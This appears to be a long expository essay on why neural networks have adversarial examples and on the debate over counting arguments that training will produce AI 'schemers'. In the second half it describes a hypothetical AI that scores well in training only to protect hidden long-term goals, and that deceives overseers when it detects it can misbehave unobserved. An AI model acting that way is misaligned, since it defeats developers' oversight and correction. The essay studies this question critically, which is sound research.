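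If networks learn the same fragile patterns, we would expect adversarial examples to transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool one network, relabelled them, and trained five other network designs on them. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a related explanation, that networks trained on similar data all come to resemble the same linear classifier. When their deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, the two models chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

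Fragile patterns explain many adversarial examples, but not all of them. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that were designed not to transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. A network without any fragile patterns could therefore still have adversarial examples.

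### Networks with random weights

One line of work does make claims about most networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers networks with random weights, like those at the start of training. The central step is easiest to follow in a fully connected network, where every unit receives every value from the previous layer.

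Rotating a random network's first-layer weights doesn't change how likely they are, so for a fixed input, drawing a random network is equivalent to keeping one network and rotating the input at random. If the network also gives opposite inputs opposite scores, as some common designs do, half of the sphere on which the input lies has a positive score and half a negative one. Nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to both halves, so the input is very probably close to a point whose score has the opposite sign. For an input with 3,072 values, the sphere inequality used earlier implies that a change of at most 5.5% of the input's length is enough to flip the sign in at least 99% of these networks.

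Daniely extends the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. One version allows any width and depth after the first layer, and another covers ReLU networks of a fixed depth. Here the rotation acts only on the list of numbers at each position, so the guarantee depends on the length of that list. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, which is too few for the theorem to apply. The proof also gives no method of finding the adversarial example, although earlier proofs for fully connected networks do. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that random deep networks are very close to linear over short distances, which proves the account of Goodfellow and colleagues in this special case. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the limits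 on width and don't need the network to be nearly linear.

These volume arguments about functions work because they specify a distribution over weights, and it is a realistic one, since people do draw starting weights this way. But training then changes the weights to alter how the network responds to the data. Adversarially trained networks also start from random weights and become much more robust, so a property of almost every network at the start can disappear by the end of training. The proofs that Daniely cites for trained networks cover only two-layer networks. Random weights may still matter after training in directions in which the data doesn't vary, because training puts little pressure on them to change there.

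### Images that a network is sure about

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in the class. After each step, they bring any pixel values outside 0 to 1 back into that range. They stop when the confidence passes 90%, then start again from new noise.

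They estimate the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the samples along their main directions of variation:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}.$$

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The other method compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. In 20 dimensions the second neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the first, and in 500 dimensions only 0.14%. This method underestimates the number of dimensions unless there are an enormous number of samples, so its high values are lower bounds.

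| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident images, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident images, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 or more |

Salvatore and colleagues summarise this as about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072 for the network, against about 20 for photographs. That comparison mixes the two methods, but the gap is very large with either method. The samples from the ordinary network look like noise to a person, even though the network classifies them as cats or trucks with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class's set fills so much of the image space that every image is close to it, and that this causes adversarial examples.

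Their model of this is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\right)^2,$$

where R is the root-mean-square radius. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no width adds 1/6, because nothing in that direction brings it closer to the point. With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a few dimensions to about 50 for all of them. (The formula itself gives only about 11 at the low end, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.)

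Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, those with higher robust accuracy had confident sets with fewer dimensions, and searches starting from noise had to go farther to reach those sets. The average squared distance was close to zero for the sets with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. Searches on a few of the most robust networks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The lowest participation ratio among these was 80, for the deer.

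### From dimension to volume, and from correlation to cause

Dimension doesn't determine volume. If you shrink a set to a thousandth of its width, both estimates of its dimension stay the same, but its volume in CIFAR-10's space falls by a factor of $10^{9216}$. In the ordinary network, the 90%-confidence set for each class has around 3,060 dimensions. But the network can't give one image 90% confidence for two classes, so the ten sets don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube.

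Each of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions, even in the robust networks, because a network that is more than 90% confident about an image stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. So "fewer dimensions" can only mean that the samples vary mostly in fewer directions.

The ellipsoid formula shows that dimension doesn't determine distance either. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but a tiny radius has an average squared distance of about 512, the same as a single point. Even the model's large ellipsoids are too far away to explain real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while attacks on ordinary networks need less than 0.5.

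The sampling method is also a problem, because a search that starts from noise and succeeds after a tiny step returns almost the same noise, and noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A high participation ratio may therefore mostly show that the set is close to noise. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and used a string of random letters as one caption. The images that matched it had as many dimensions as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom", more than 135,000 out of 150,528. The number of dimensions can't depend much on how broad a concept the network has learned, because the random letters don't express a concept.

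We can instead infer a set's volume from its distance to noise images. Noise is spread evenly over the cube, so the cube's isoperimetric inequality applies to it, but not to photographs. If at least half of all noise images are more than 10 away from a set (a squared distance of 100), the set fills less than one part in $10^{138}$ of the cube. The confident sets of the most robust networks are probably that small, although the searches may have missed closer points. A set that is very close to almost all noise images could be far larger, but it isn't necessarily.

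An image can have a misclassified image close to it even when most of the images around it are classified correctly, as the noise tests by Szegedy and colleagues already showed. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images from pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Random changes up to twice as large as the adversarial ones fooled the network on only 0.17% of those images, even with 2,000 tries for each.

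The correlation across the 18 networks doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Adversarial training could both raise robust accuracy and shrink the confident sets, and nobody in the study tested whether reducing the dimension by other means improves robustness. Differences in confidence could also explain the correlation. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often exceed 95%, so a threshold of 90% selects much more extreme images for the robust networks.

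One of the 18 networks is also hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness requires a large fall in dimension. Its robust accuracy is 43%, compared with zero for the ordinary network, but its participation ratio for frogs is still 3,016.

### Features that share neurons

Other recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Many researchers think networks represent each feature as a direction in the space of their neurons' activity. A layer with d neurons has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

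Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that all the interference adds to one target. The small effects add up as they do in the linear account, but across features instead of pixels.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) directly varied the amount of superposition in small models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In real image networks, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They trained a separate model to break a network's activity down into features. This worked better on networks made robust by adversarial training, which suggests that those networks have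 less interference. No one knows how to change superposition alone in a real network, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability comes from interference.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict the direction of the attack. Their small networks pass evidence about many classes through a narrow layer. The attacks they found matched the predicted direction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored about 0. This close match is largely expected, because the networks are linear and the attack follows the slope, which in a linear network is very nearly the predicted direction by construction.

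Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative. The share of attacks that also fooled a second model rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' arrangements of features became more alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them. The superposition explanation relies on high-dimensional space having room for many nearly perpendicular directions, but it isn't a claim about the volume of an error set.

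### How the accounts could all be true

Suppose a small change to a photograph of a dog makes two separately trained networks classify it as a cat. Their training photographs probably contain faint, fragile patterns that go with cats, and training for accuracy led both networks to rely on them. This would explain why both are sensitive to the same change. The change takes effect because the networks respond almost linearly over short distances, so tiny changes to thousands of values add up. If the patterns share neurons with other features, they interfere with each other, and an attacker can use those features as well.

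A change that fools only one of the networks probably has a different cause. It may exploit weights that training left near their random starting values, in directions that the photographs never use, or an arrangement of features that the other network doesn't share. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference could also explain the experiment with relabelled images, since an attack might activate combinations of useful features. That would make the two accounts hard to distinguish by observing only a network's behaviour.

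Adversarial training probably affects all of these causes at once. It penalises reliance on fragile patterns, gives the network examples in directions that ordinary photographs don't cover, and, in the small models, reduces interference. Robust networks would then differ from ordinary ones in all three respects, and their confident sets would be farther from noise whichever cause matters most. To measure each cause's contribution, researchers would have to change one and hold the others fixed, which so far they have managed mainly in small artificial models.

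## The counting argument about goals and the overfitting objection

Ordinary and adversarial training can produce very different networks from the same photographs. Many functions fit the data, so a network's behaviour on new inputs depends on which one its training reaches. The argument that training will probably produce a schemer also concerns which candidate training reaches, but there the candidates differ in their goals.

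Carlsmith sets out the argument for an AI that can plan and knows it is in training. Suppose its developers reward it for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is one bounded run of a task. The AI will score well if it values gold coins in the episode, as the developers intend, but also if it values the reward itself or something that almost always goes along with the coins. These goals are all fairly specific, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode and still decide to collect coins, because scoring well now may protect that goal from further training. The claim that there are "more" schemers is based on this difference.

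### Strict and hazy versions

The strict counting argument moves directly from the claim that schemers outnumber other high-scoring models to the conclusion that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith is unsure how to justify this step. The most natural reading is that it assumes training is equally likely to produce any individual model that scores well, but schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect which one training produces. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some evidence that Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant, but he may simply prefer Mexican food.

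Carlsmith also shows how training might overcome a large ratio in relatively few steps. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and one step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps would have to favour non-schemers. Since both kinds of model are assumed to score well, that preference would have to come from something else, such as the computation a schemer uses to work out how to deceive.

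Carlsmith is moved by the version he calls the "hazy counting argument", though he considers it unprincipled and informal. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason why training would avoid them, the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters in this version. For example, Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that an AI behaves well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that depends on one odd goal.

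### Four-digit addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training examples. By the parody's reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should produce one of them.

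They apply this to an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function gives one answer for each pair, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answers to all 992 training problems removes only about 4,267 of those digits and leaves roughly $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions that fit the training data perfectly.

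One of these functions, drawn at random, would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries. The trained networks generalized even though only about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of these functions gets more than half of the new problems right. That share was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute directly, but it can be calculated using logarithms.

The same count also wrongly predicts that larger networks generalize worse, because they can compute more functions and nearly all of those do badly on new data. Wider networks usually generalize better, at least when researchers adjust the starting weights and the size of the training steps to the width. Training therefore doesn't draw evenly from the functions that fit the data.

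Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can compute the bad functions by building networks that do, so the count can't be defended by saying it should have left those functions out. They trained networks on the usual examples but added a term to the loss that rewarded doing badly on a second set. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data. On a third set, not used in training at all, they were right less than 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for the network from ordinary training.

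So bad solutions exist, and gradient descent can find them when the loss rewards them. The poisoned networks also seem to lie quite close to the ones that ordinary training finds, although the evidence is a plot that projects the weights into two dimensions and may distort the distances. As with adversarial examples, a nearby bad point matters only if the search is directed toward it, and the ordinary loss does not direct training toward failure on new data.

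### Indifference among what?

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no reason favours any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one describes the possibilities, as Bertrand's paradox about the random chord shows. In a circle of radius 1, a chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. The paradox's three procedures for choosing a chord are therefore all ways of choosing one number, the chord's distance from the centre.

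Choosing a random point on a radius makes every distance from 0 to 1 equally likely, which gives 1/2. Choosing random endpoints makes larger distances more likely, which lowers the answer to 1/3, and choosing a random midpoint makes them more likely still, which lowers it to 1/4. Each procedure spreads probability evenly over one quantity but not over the others. Similarly, an even spread over functions is very uneven over a network's weights, and vice versa.

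Belrose and Pope also use the example of a falling die. It can turn to any orientation, but if it were equally likely to come to rest in each one, dice would often end up on a corner. They conclude that the principle of indifference is false in general. That would defeat the hazy argument as well as the strict one, because the appeal to "lots of ways" also assumes that those ways are roughly equally likely.

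Carlsmith answered in the comments that people still need some method for cases where they know very little. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and you know nothing else, it's hard to see an alternative to spreading your suspicion more or less evenly. He also said that it would have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had trained large networks. In his view, learning that it doesn't happen is weak evidence about AI goals, just as learning that Bob went golfing in a city full of cinemas is weak evidence about his taste in restaurants.

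This reply seems right about the limits of the parody. The addition example refutes the assumption of an even spread over functions, but concluding that training probably avoids schemers also requires a property that generalizing networks share with non-schemers and that schemers lack. Belrose and Pope briefly suggest low sensitivity to small changes in input. Networks tend to learn functions with this property, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues indicate that it can get away with misbehaving. However, an AI with a detailed picture of its situation might not register those cues as a small change in input.

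### Is there a goal to count?

Some philosophers want to keep a restricted principle of indifference. Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to the more fundamental of two quantities, the one that explains the other. Someone could use this restriction to distinguish the argument about schemers from the parody. If an AI has a "goal slot" that explains its behaviour, we may spread probability evenly over the slot's possible contents, but not over the functions the AI computes.

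Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks have such a slot. The rest of the network would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in order to work with any goal, and networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than ones assembled from reusable parts. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, and that people use the word "goal" to summarize the resulting behaviour.

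They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not be its goal in any interesting sense. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If the system generates more and more plans, it will find adversarial examples to the classifier, such as a plan in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It won't start blackmailing the hospital's administrators to prevent lawsuits.

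The example is a good reason not to assume that a score inside a system will turn into a far-reaching ambition, but it doesn't show that this never happens. People represent some of their goals explicitly, and those goals explain what they do, as when someone books a flight because they want to be in New York. If future AIs plan in a similar way, it won't matter much whether a philosopher would call their goals fundamental.

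### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments himself, agreed that counting over functions is unsound. But he objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things, and that a proper count doesn't predict overfitting.

His preferred illustration is a computer that reads its program, a string of bits, from an endless tape on which each bit is set by a fair coin flip. A program k bits long runs on a share $2^{-k}$ of all tapes, because the bits after it can be anything. A uniform distribution over tapes therefore gives a very uneven distribution over functions, with most of the weight on those that have short programs.

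We can redo the addition example this way. Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, so that it runs on a share $2^{-1000}$ of the tapes. A program that reads its answers from a table has to contain the right answers to the 992 training problems. The probability that random bits supply those answers is about $2^{-14{,}173}$, even if we ignore the bits for the instruction to read the table. This is the combined weight of all the functions that fit the data by luck. Although there are an enormous number of them, addition outweighs them all together by a factor of more than $10^{3{,}900}$. If we count tapes, we should therefore predict that the computer will add.

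Belrose rejected this as a model of training because a neural network has a fixed size, structure and running time, and gradient descent adjusts its weights instead of searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that he had used the tapes only to expose a mistake in the parody, and that he would happily count over a network's weights instead. But he thinks nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do that effectively for something like deception.

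### What counting adds to simplicity

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks counting and simplicity are two ways of describing one argument. "The goal is helpfulness" is one entry in a very long list that includes "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus". Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter program than "the goal is helpfulness", and if the program ends at "is", the computer takes whatever random bits come next as the goal. If it takes ten bits to name a goal, there are 1,024 possible names, and a program that specifies helpfulness has 1/1,024 of the weight of one that leaves the ten bits to chance.

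Byrnes also explains why the parody doesn't carry over to schemers. A network that memorizes must store the training answers, which took 14,173 bits in the addition example. A capable schemer doesn't need to store them, because giving the right answers in training is a good way to pursue whatever goal it has. A preference for short programs can therefore work against overfitting without working against schemers.

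This assumes that the abilities a schemer needs don't count against it. Byrnes grants that very few programs can deceive people and make long-term plans, so a count is evidence against those abilities too. He sets this aside because the question is about powerful AI, which would have such abilities anyway. He also grants that deception takes extra computation, which would count against schemers if training favours fast programs as well as short ones. He agrees that if something else rules out scheming, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom.

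"Simplicity" has several meanings in this debate, and Carlsmith complains that people often leave it vague. Hubinger means the length of the code for an algorithm. Belrose and Pope point out that if "simple" just means "has a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions", then calling schemers simple already assumes that they are likely. They offer a second parody, in which a network trained on addition fits the training data and gives the same constant answer to everything else. By the parody's logic, training should prefer this network because a constant is simpler than addition. However, the whole program also has to tell training problems from new ones, which isn't simple. A schemer needs similar added complexity if it has to recognize when it is no longer in training, though its general knowledge of the world might already let it do this.

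Zack Davis, who began the exchange with Byrnes, asked what the counting adds once simplicity sets the weights. Almost every possible value for a biased coin's bias is wrong, but if the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, you can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The number of wrong values is irrelevant because the data make nearly all of them improbable.

Davis also gave a case from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Researchers trained an agent on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels fixed this. Astronomically many strange rules would also have matched those levels, and the agent learned none of them. (For Byrnes this is weak evidence about schemers, because an agent like that has no ability to scheme.)

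Another participant replied that a weighted count, which multiplies the number of cases by their relative probability, is still a count. On this view, every measure that seems reasonable puts most of its weight on goals that people would not want. Davis asked why the same claim wouldn't rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis or assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't include.

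Part of the disagreement is about what counts as unwanted. Practically every trained classifier differs from the ideal one somewhere, as adversarial examples show, but still sorts ordinary photographs well. So most solutions that fit the training data are almost certainly not exactly what we wanted, but deep learning can still be useful. The argument about schemers requires dangerous solutions to have most of the weight under some measure over solutions. Nobody in the exchange defined such a measure and showed that they do.

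### Counting weights instead of functions

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so counting functions and counting weight settings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a small network has 20 weights, each with 16 possible values. One function fits the training data and generalizes. It needs particular values for five weights, and the other 15 can take any value. A million other functions fit the data but fail elsewhere, and each needs particular values for 15 weights, leaving five free.

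The bad functions outnumber the good one by a million to one. But $16^{15}$ weight settings produce the good function and only $16^5$ produce each bad one, so the good function has about 1.1 million times as many settings as all the bad ones combined. Real weights take a great many values, so researchers speak of volume in the space of weights, but the reversal happens for the same reason. A function that places fewer constraints on the weights fills more of the space. Carlsmith notes that the number of weight settings on a real computer is finite, so someone could in principle count them.

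There is more reason to use this measure than an even spread over functions, because developers draw the starting weights at random from a known distribution. Belrose said that using this distribution would be legitimate, but that the argument would no longer be a counting argument in the sense the post attacks. It would rely on how people set up training, not on the principle of indifference. Whether schemers take up more of the weight space than non-schemers is then an empirical question, which a long list of possible goals doesn't answer.

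### Training without gradient descent

Several groups have tested how far volume explains the success of ordinary networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, identified each function by the labels it gives to a set of test inputs. They trained networks many times from different random starts and recorded how often each function came up. They also estimated how often each function would come up among networks with random weights that made no training errors. Sampling such networks directly would have taken far too long, so they used a mathematical approximation to very wide networks.

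The two probabilities matched closely across a range of network designs and data sets, and the random draws strongly favoured simple functions with few errors on new data. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalize mainly because of how weights translate into functions, and that gradient descent makes a smaller difference. That would explain why the parody fails, since the bad functions are far more numerous but each occupies very little of the space of possible weights.

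Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. One of their methods is to draw complete sets of random weights until one gets every training example right. The chance of success falls very quickly as the training set grows, so this is practical only with a handful of examples. In that setting, the networks found this way did about as well on test data as networks trained by gradient descent. Goldstein, whose group had made the poisoned networks, also worked on this paper. Together the two results fit a picture in which bad solutions are everywhere but occupy little volume.

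In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) later compared random networks that fit a small training set with networks trained by gradient descent. Making the networks wider improved generalization, but the improvement came from gradient descent, not volume. Making them deeper hurt generalization about equally in both kinds. So volume alone can't explain the success of wide networks, which Belrose and Pope had used as evidence against the parody.

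In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the volume of the region around a network's weights in which its behaviour stays about the same. This region was smaller for networks that had overfitted and generalized badly, as one would expect if good solutions are favoured because they occupy more volume.

None of these experiments involved goals. Applying the method to schemers would mean comparing the volume of the weights that make an AI scheme with the volume of those that make it behave equally well for other reasons. This would require a test that detects scheming even when the behaviour in training is identical, and the networks involved would be far too large to find by guessing their weights. One would also need to know that volume still predicts what training finds in its later stages, which start from a trained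 network rather than random weights.

### The process that draws the sample

In May 2026, a commenter on the forum post that had retold Bertrand's paradox debated with its author whether uncertainty about the measure strengthens or weakens the argument about goals. The commenter accepted that nobody knows the right space to draw from, but claimed that friendly goals occupy a tiny part of almost any such space unless someone builds in a lot of specific information. The author replied that this claim is itself a counting argument, over possible spaces instead of goals, and has the same weakness.

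The commenter then proposed a definite space, all the possible weights of an enormous language model. The commenter argued that a tiny fraction of these settings would produce a superintelligent AI, and that only a tiny fraction of those AIs would be friendly. The author conceded that this was a more reasonable starting point, but replied that of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet intelligent animals commonly have legs, because evolution selects for them.

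Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, similarly compares the counting argument to creationist arguments that a working protein is too improbable to have arisen by chance. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than assembling them from scratch. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% similar, so the step from one to the other is short. In the same way, developers build each AI from human data and earlier systems rather than drawing it from the space of all possible minds.

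Like the example of the car parts, these comparisons show that selection can make a rare property common. They don't show that training selects for friendly goals. Selection can just as well favour something nobody wanted, and if an AI behaves well in training only as a means to something else, selection on its behaviour may not distinguish it from an AI with friendly goals. The post's author said that creating a process that favours the legs turned out not to be very hard, but that nobody knows how hard it is to create one that favours AIs that don't kill people.

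The commenter made up some odds on the spot to show how counting and training might fit together. A superintelligent network with random weights would have a one in $10^{9{,}999}$ chance of being friendly. Building it from a model that had first learned from human text might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training might raise it to perhaps 50%. On those figures, training raises the chance by almost ten thousand orders of magnitude, enough to outweigh the original count.

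## Why the geometric argument needs no prior over classifiers

The theorem about the sphere holds for every classifier with a given error rate, however it was trained, whereas the commenter's odds depend almost entirely on what training does.

The geometric theorem holds for every classifier that meets its conditions, so its conclusion doesn't depend on how likely each classifier is. Similarly, if all 1,000 tickets in a lottery drum are blank, we can predict a blank without knowing how the ticket is drawn. We would need to know that if only 990 were blank, because some ways of drawing could favor the other 10.

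Let Q stand for the unknown probabilities with which some training method produces different classifiers. Call a classifier fragile if at least 99% of inputs have an error within 0.21 of them. On the sphere in 500 dimensions, every classifier with an error rate of at least 1% is fragile, so

$$Q(\text{fragile} \mid \text{error rate} \ge 1\%) = 1$$

for every Q that can produce such a classifier. A prior over classifiers, meaning a probability for each one before training starts, would add nothing. The matching quantity for goals is Q(schemer | does well in training). If some of the AIs that do well are schemers and some aren't, this can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on Q. Knowing that schemers make up 99.9% of a list of candidates doesn't narrow the range at all.

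| | Geometric argument | Counting argument about goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | every error set of at least a given size | most of the possible goals |
| Source of the probabilities | the data distribution | how often training would produce each goal |
| Distance | the change an attacker may make | none |
| Conclusion | almost every input has an error nearby | training will probably produce a schemer |
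| How the bad case comes about | an attacker searches for it | training happens to produce it |

The "almost every" in the geometric theorem refers to inputs, which are drawn at random from the data distribution. The task fixes that distribution, and anyone with fresh test inputs can sample it. If a classifier gets 100 of 10,000 test inputs wrong, its error rate is 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. To sample goals in the same way, researchers would have to train the same advanced AI many times and reliably identify its goals each time.

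The limit on distance, such as 8 steps out of 255, is partly a convention, but researchers state it in advance, and anyone can redo the calculation with another. An attacker's search within that limit then turns a rare error into a common one. The counting argument has no equivalent of this search, so any prediction about the outcome of training has to rest on the share of schemers alone.

### What the theorem takes from outside

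The theorem applies only to classifiers with an error rate above zero, and whether a classifier has one depends on its training. Gilmer and colleagues describe their result as reducing the question of why models are vulnerable to the question of why they make a small number of errors. The second question is easier to investigate because it concerns a single number, the error rate, which researchers can usually estimate from a test set.

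Testing can't always supply the error rate the theorem needs. The ReLU network in "Adversarial Spheres" made no errors on its test set, which gives only an upper limit on its error rate, and the theorem needs a lower limit. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about this network, and only the adversarial attack showed that it had errors close to correctly classified points.

The theorem also requires concentration of measure, which has to be measured for each dataset, and the measurements with half-spaces showed that CIFAR-10 photographs have far too little of it. Most of the explanation for adversarial examples in photographs therefore has to come from which classifiers training selects. The dispute about AI goals is similarly about what training selects.

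### A theorem and a count in one paper

Gilmer and colleagues also begin a counting argument by noting that the quadratic network can be almost perfectly accurate in very many ways. They suggest that image networks may similarly have many ways to generalize impressively without a human-level understanding of the task.

Suppose we draw each of the 500 coefficients at random between 0.3 and 1.3. The network is flawless only if all of them fall between about 0.59 and 1, which has a probability below $10^{-194}$. Almost all other choices of coefficients give a network that misclassifies fewer than one point in $10^{15}$ on either sphere. The theorem applies to all these flawed networks, but at such a low error rate it allows the mean distance to the nearest error to be as large as about 0.35.

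A counting argument would predict that training ends at a flawed network, since the odds against drawing a flawless one at random are more than $10^{194}$ to one. Training did end at a flawed network when it used a million examples, but the same design reached a flawless one with an unlimited supply. The count is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference, but the amount of data can. The odds also depend on the interval from which we draw the coefficients, and every network is flawless if we draw them between 0.6 and 1.

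### When volume predicts what training finds

Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume in weight space, which is a less arbitrary measure, but evidence is mixed on how well this volume predicts the result of training.

Random networks generalized worse than trained ones in Peleg and Hein's experiments, which used at most 32 training examples. With much larger training sets, Yang and colleagues found that networks that generalized at least as well as trained ones often occupied most of the volume. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested intermediate training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing.

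They simplified the networks so that every weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and thus about $10^{22{,}866}$ possible settings. To estimate how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to enter it again. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the total penalty on each one gives an estimate of how many settings it contains.

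Across three designs, gradient descent's advantage over a random draw generally shrank as the training set grew. This gives some support for using volume as a guide, at least for small networks with plenty of data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize* (2025) also proves results for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. Parameter settings that generalize well make up most of the volume when the network is deep compared with its width, but not when it is wide compared with its depth, in which case gradient descent is needed to find them. So even for performance on ordinary test data, volume is a reliable guide only under certain conditions.

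Pakman and colleagues also object that treating volume as a basic explanation is either "tautological or ill-defined". Whether a network generalizes well depends on the data used to test it, so the training set alone doesn't determine which settings to count. Counting schemers raises the same problem, because whether an AI is a schemer depends partly on what it would do outside training.

### What physicists require of a volume argument

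Physicists and philosophers have a much older dispute about when the size of a region explains what a system does. Suppose a partition confines a gas to the left half of a box. When someone removes the partition, the gas spreads out and never gathers on the left again. The positions and velocities of its N particles form one point in a space of 6N dimensions, and this point moves along a path set by the laws of motion. Nearly all the available space consists of states in which the gas has spread out, which physicists call equilibrium. Reichert (2023), in *The Ergodic Hypothesis*, quotes an estimate by Roger Penrose that these states occupy $10^N$ times as much of the space as all others, where N is around $10^{24}$ for a medium-sized object.

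A state is "typical" if it has a property that the vast majority of states share. In the boldest version of the typicality account, the gas spreads out simply because equilibrium states are typical. In *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, Frigg (2010) rejects this because a region doesn't attract paths just by being large. He borrows a counterexample from Jos Uffink. The points on a single path have no volume, so points off the path are typical, but the gas never leaves its path.

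Frigg and Werndl, in their survey *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, imagine laws under which nothing moves. The gas would stay on the left even though the equilibrium region would be as large as ever. The gas would also never reach equilibrium if a surface that no path crosses separated it from that region. The physicist Sheldon Goldstein, who defends typicality, writes that the laws would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep the gas from reaching equilibrium. Frigg and Werndl answer that this is a vague condition on the dynamics, and that the account was supposed to need no such conditions.

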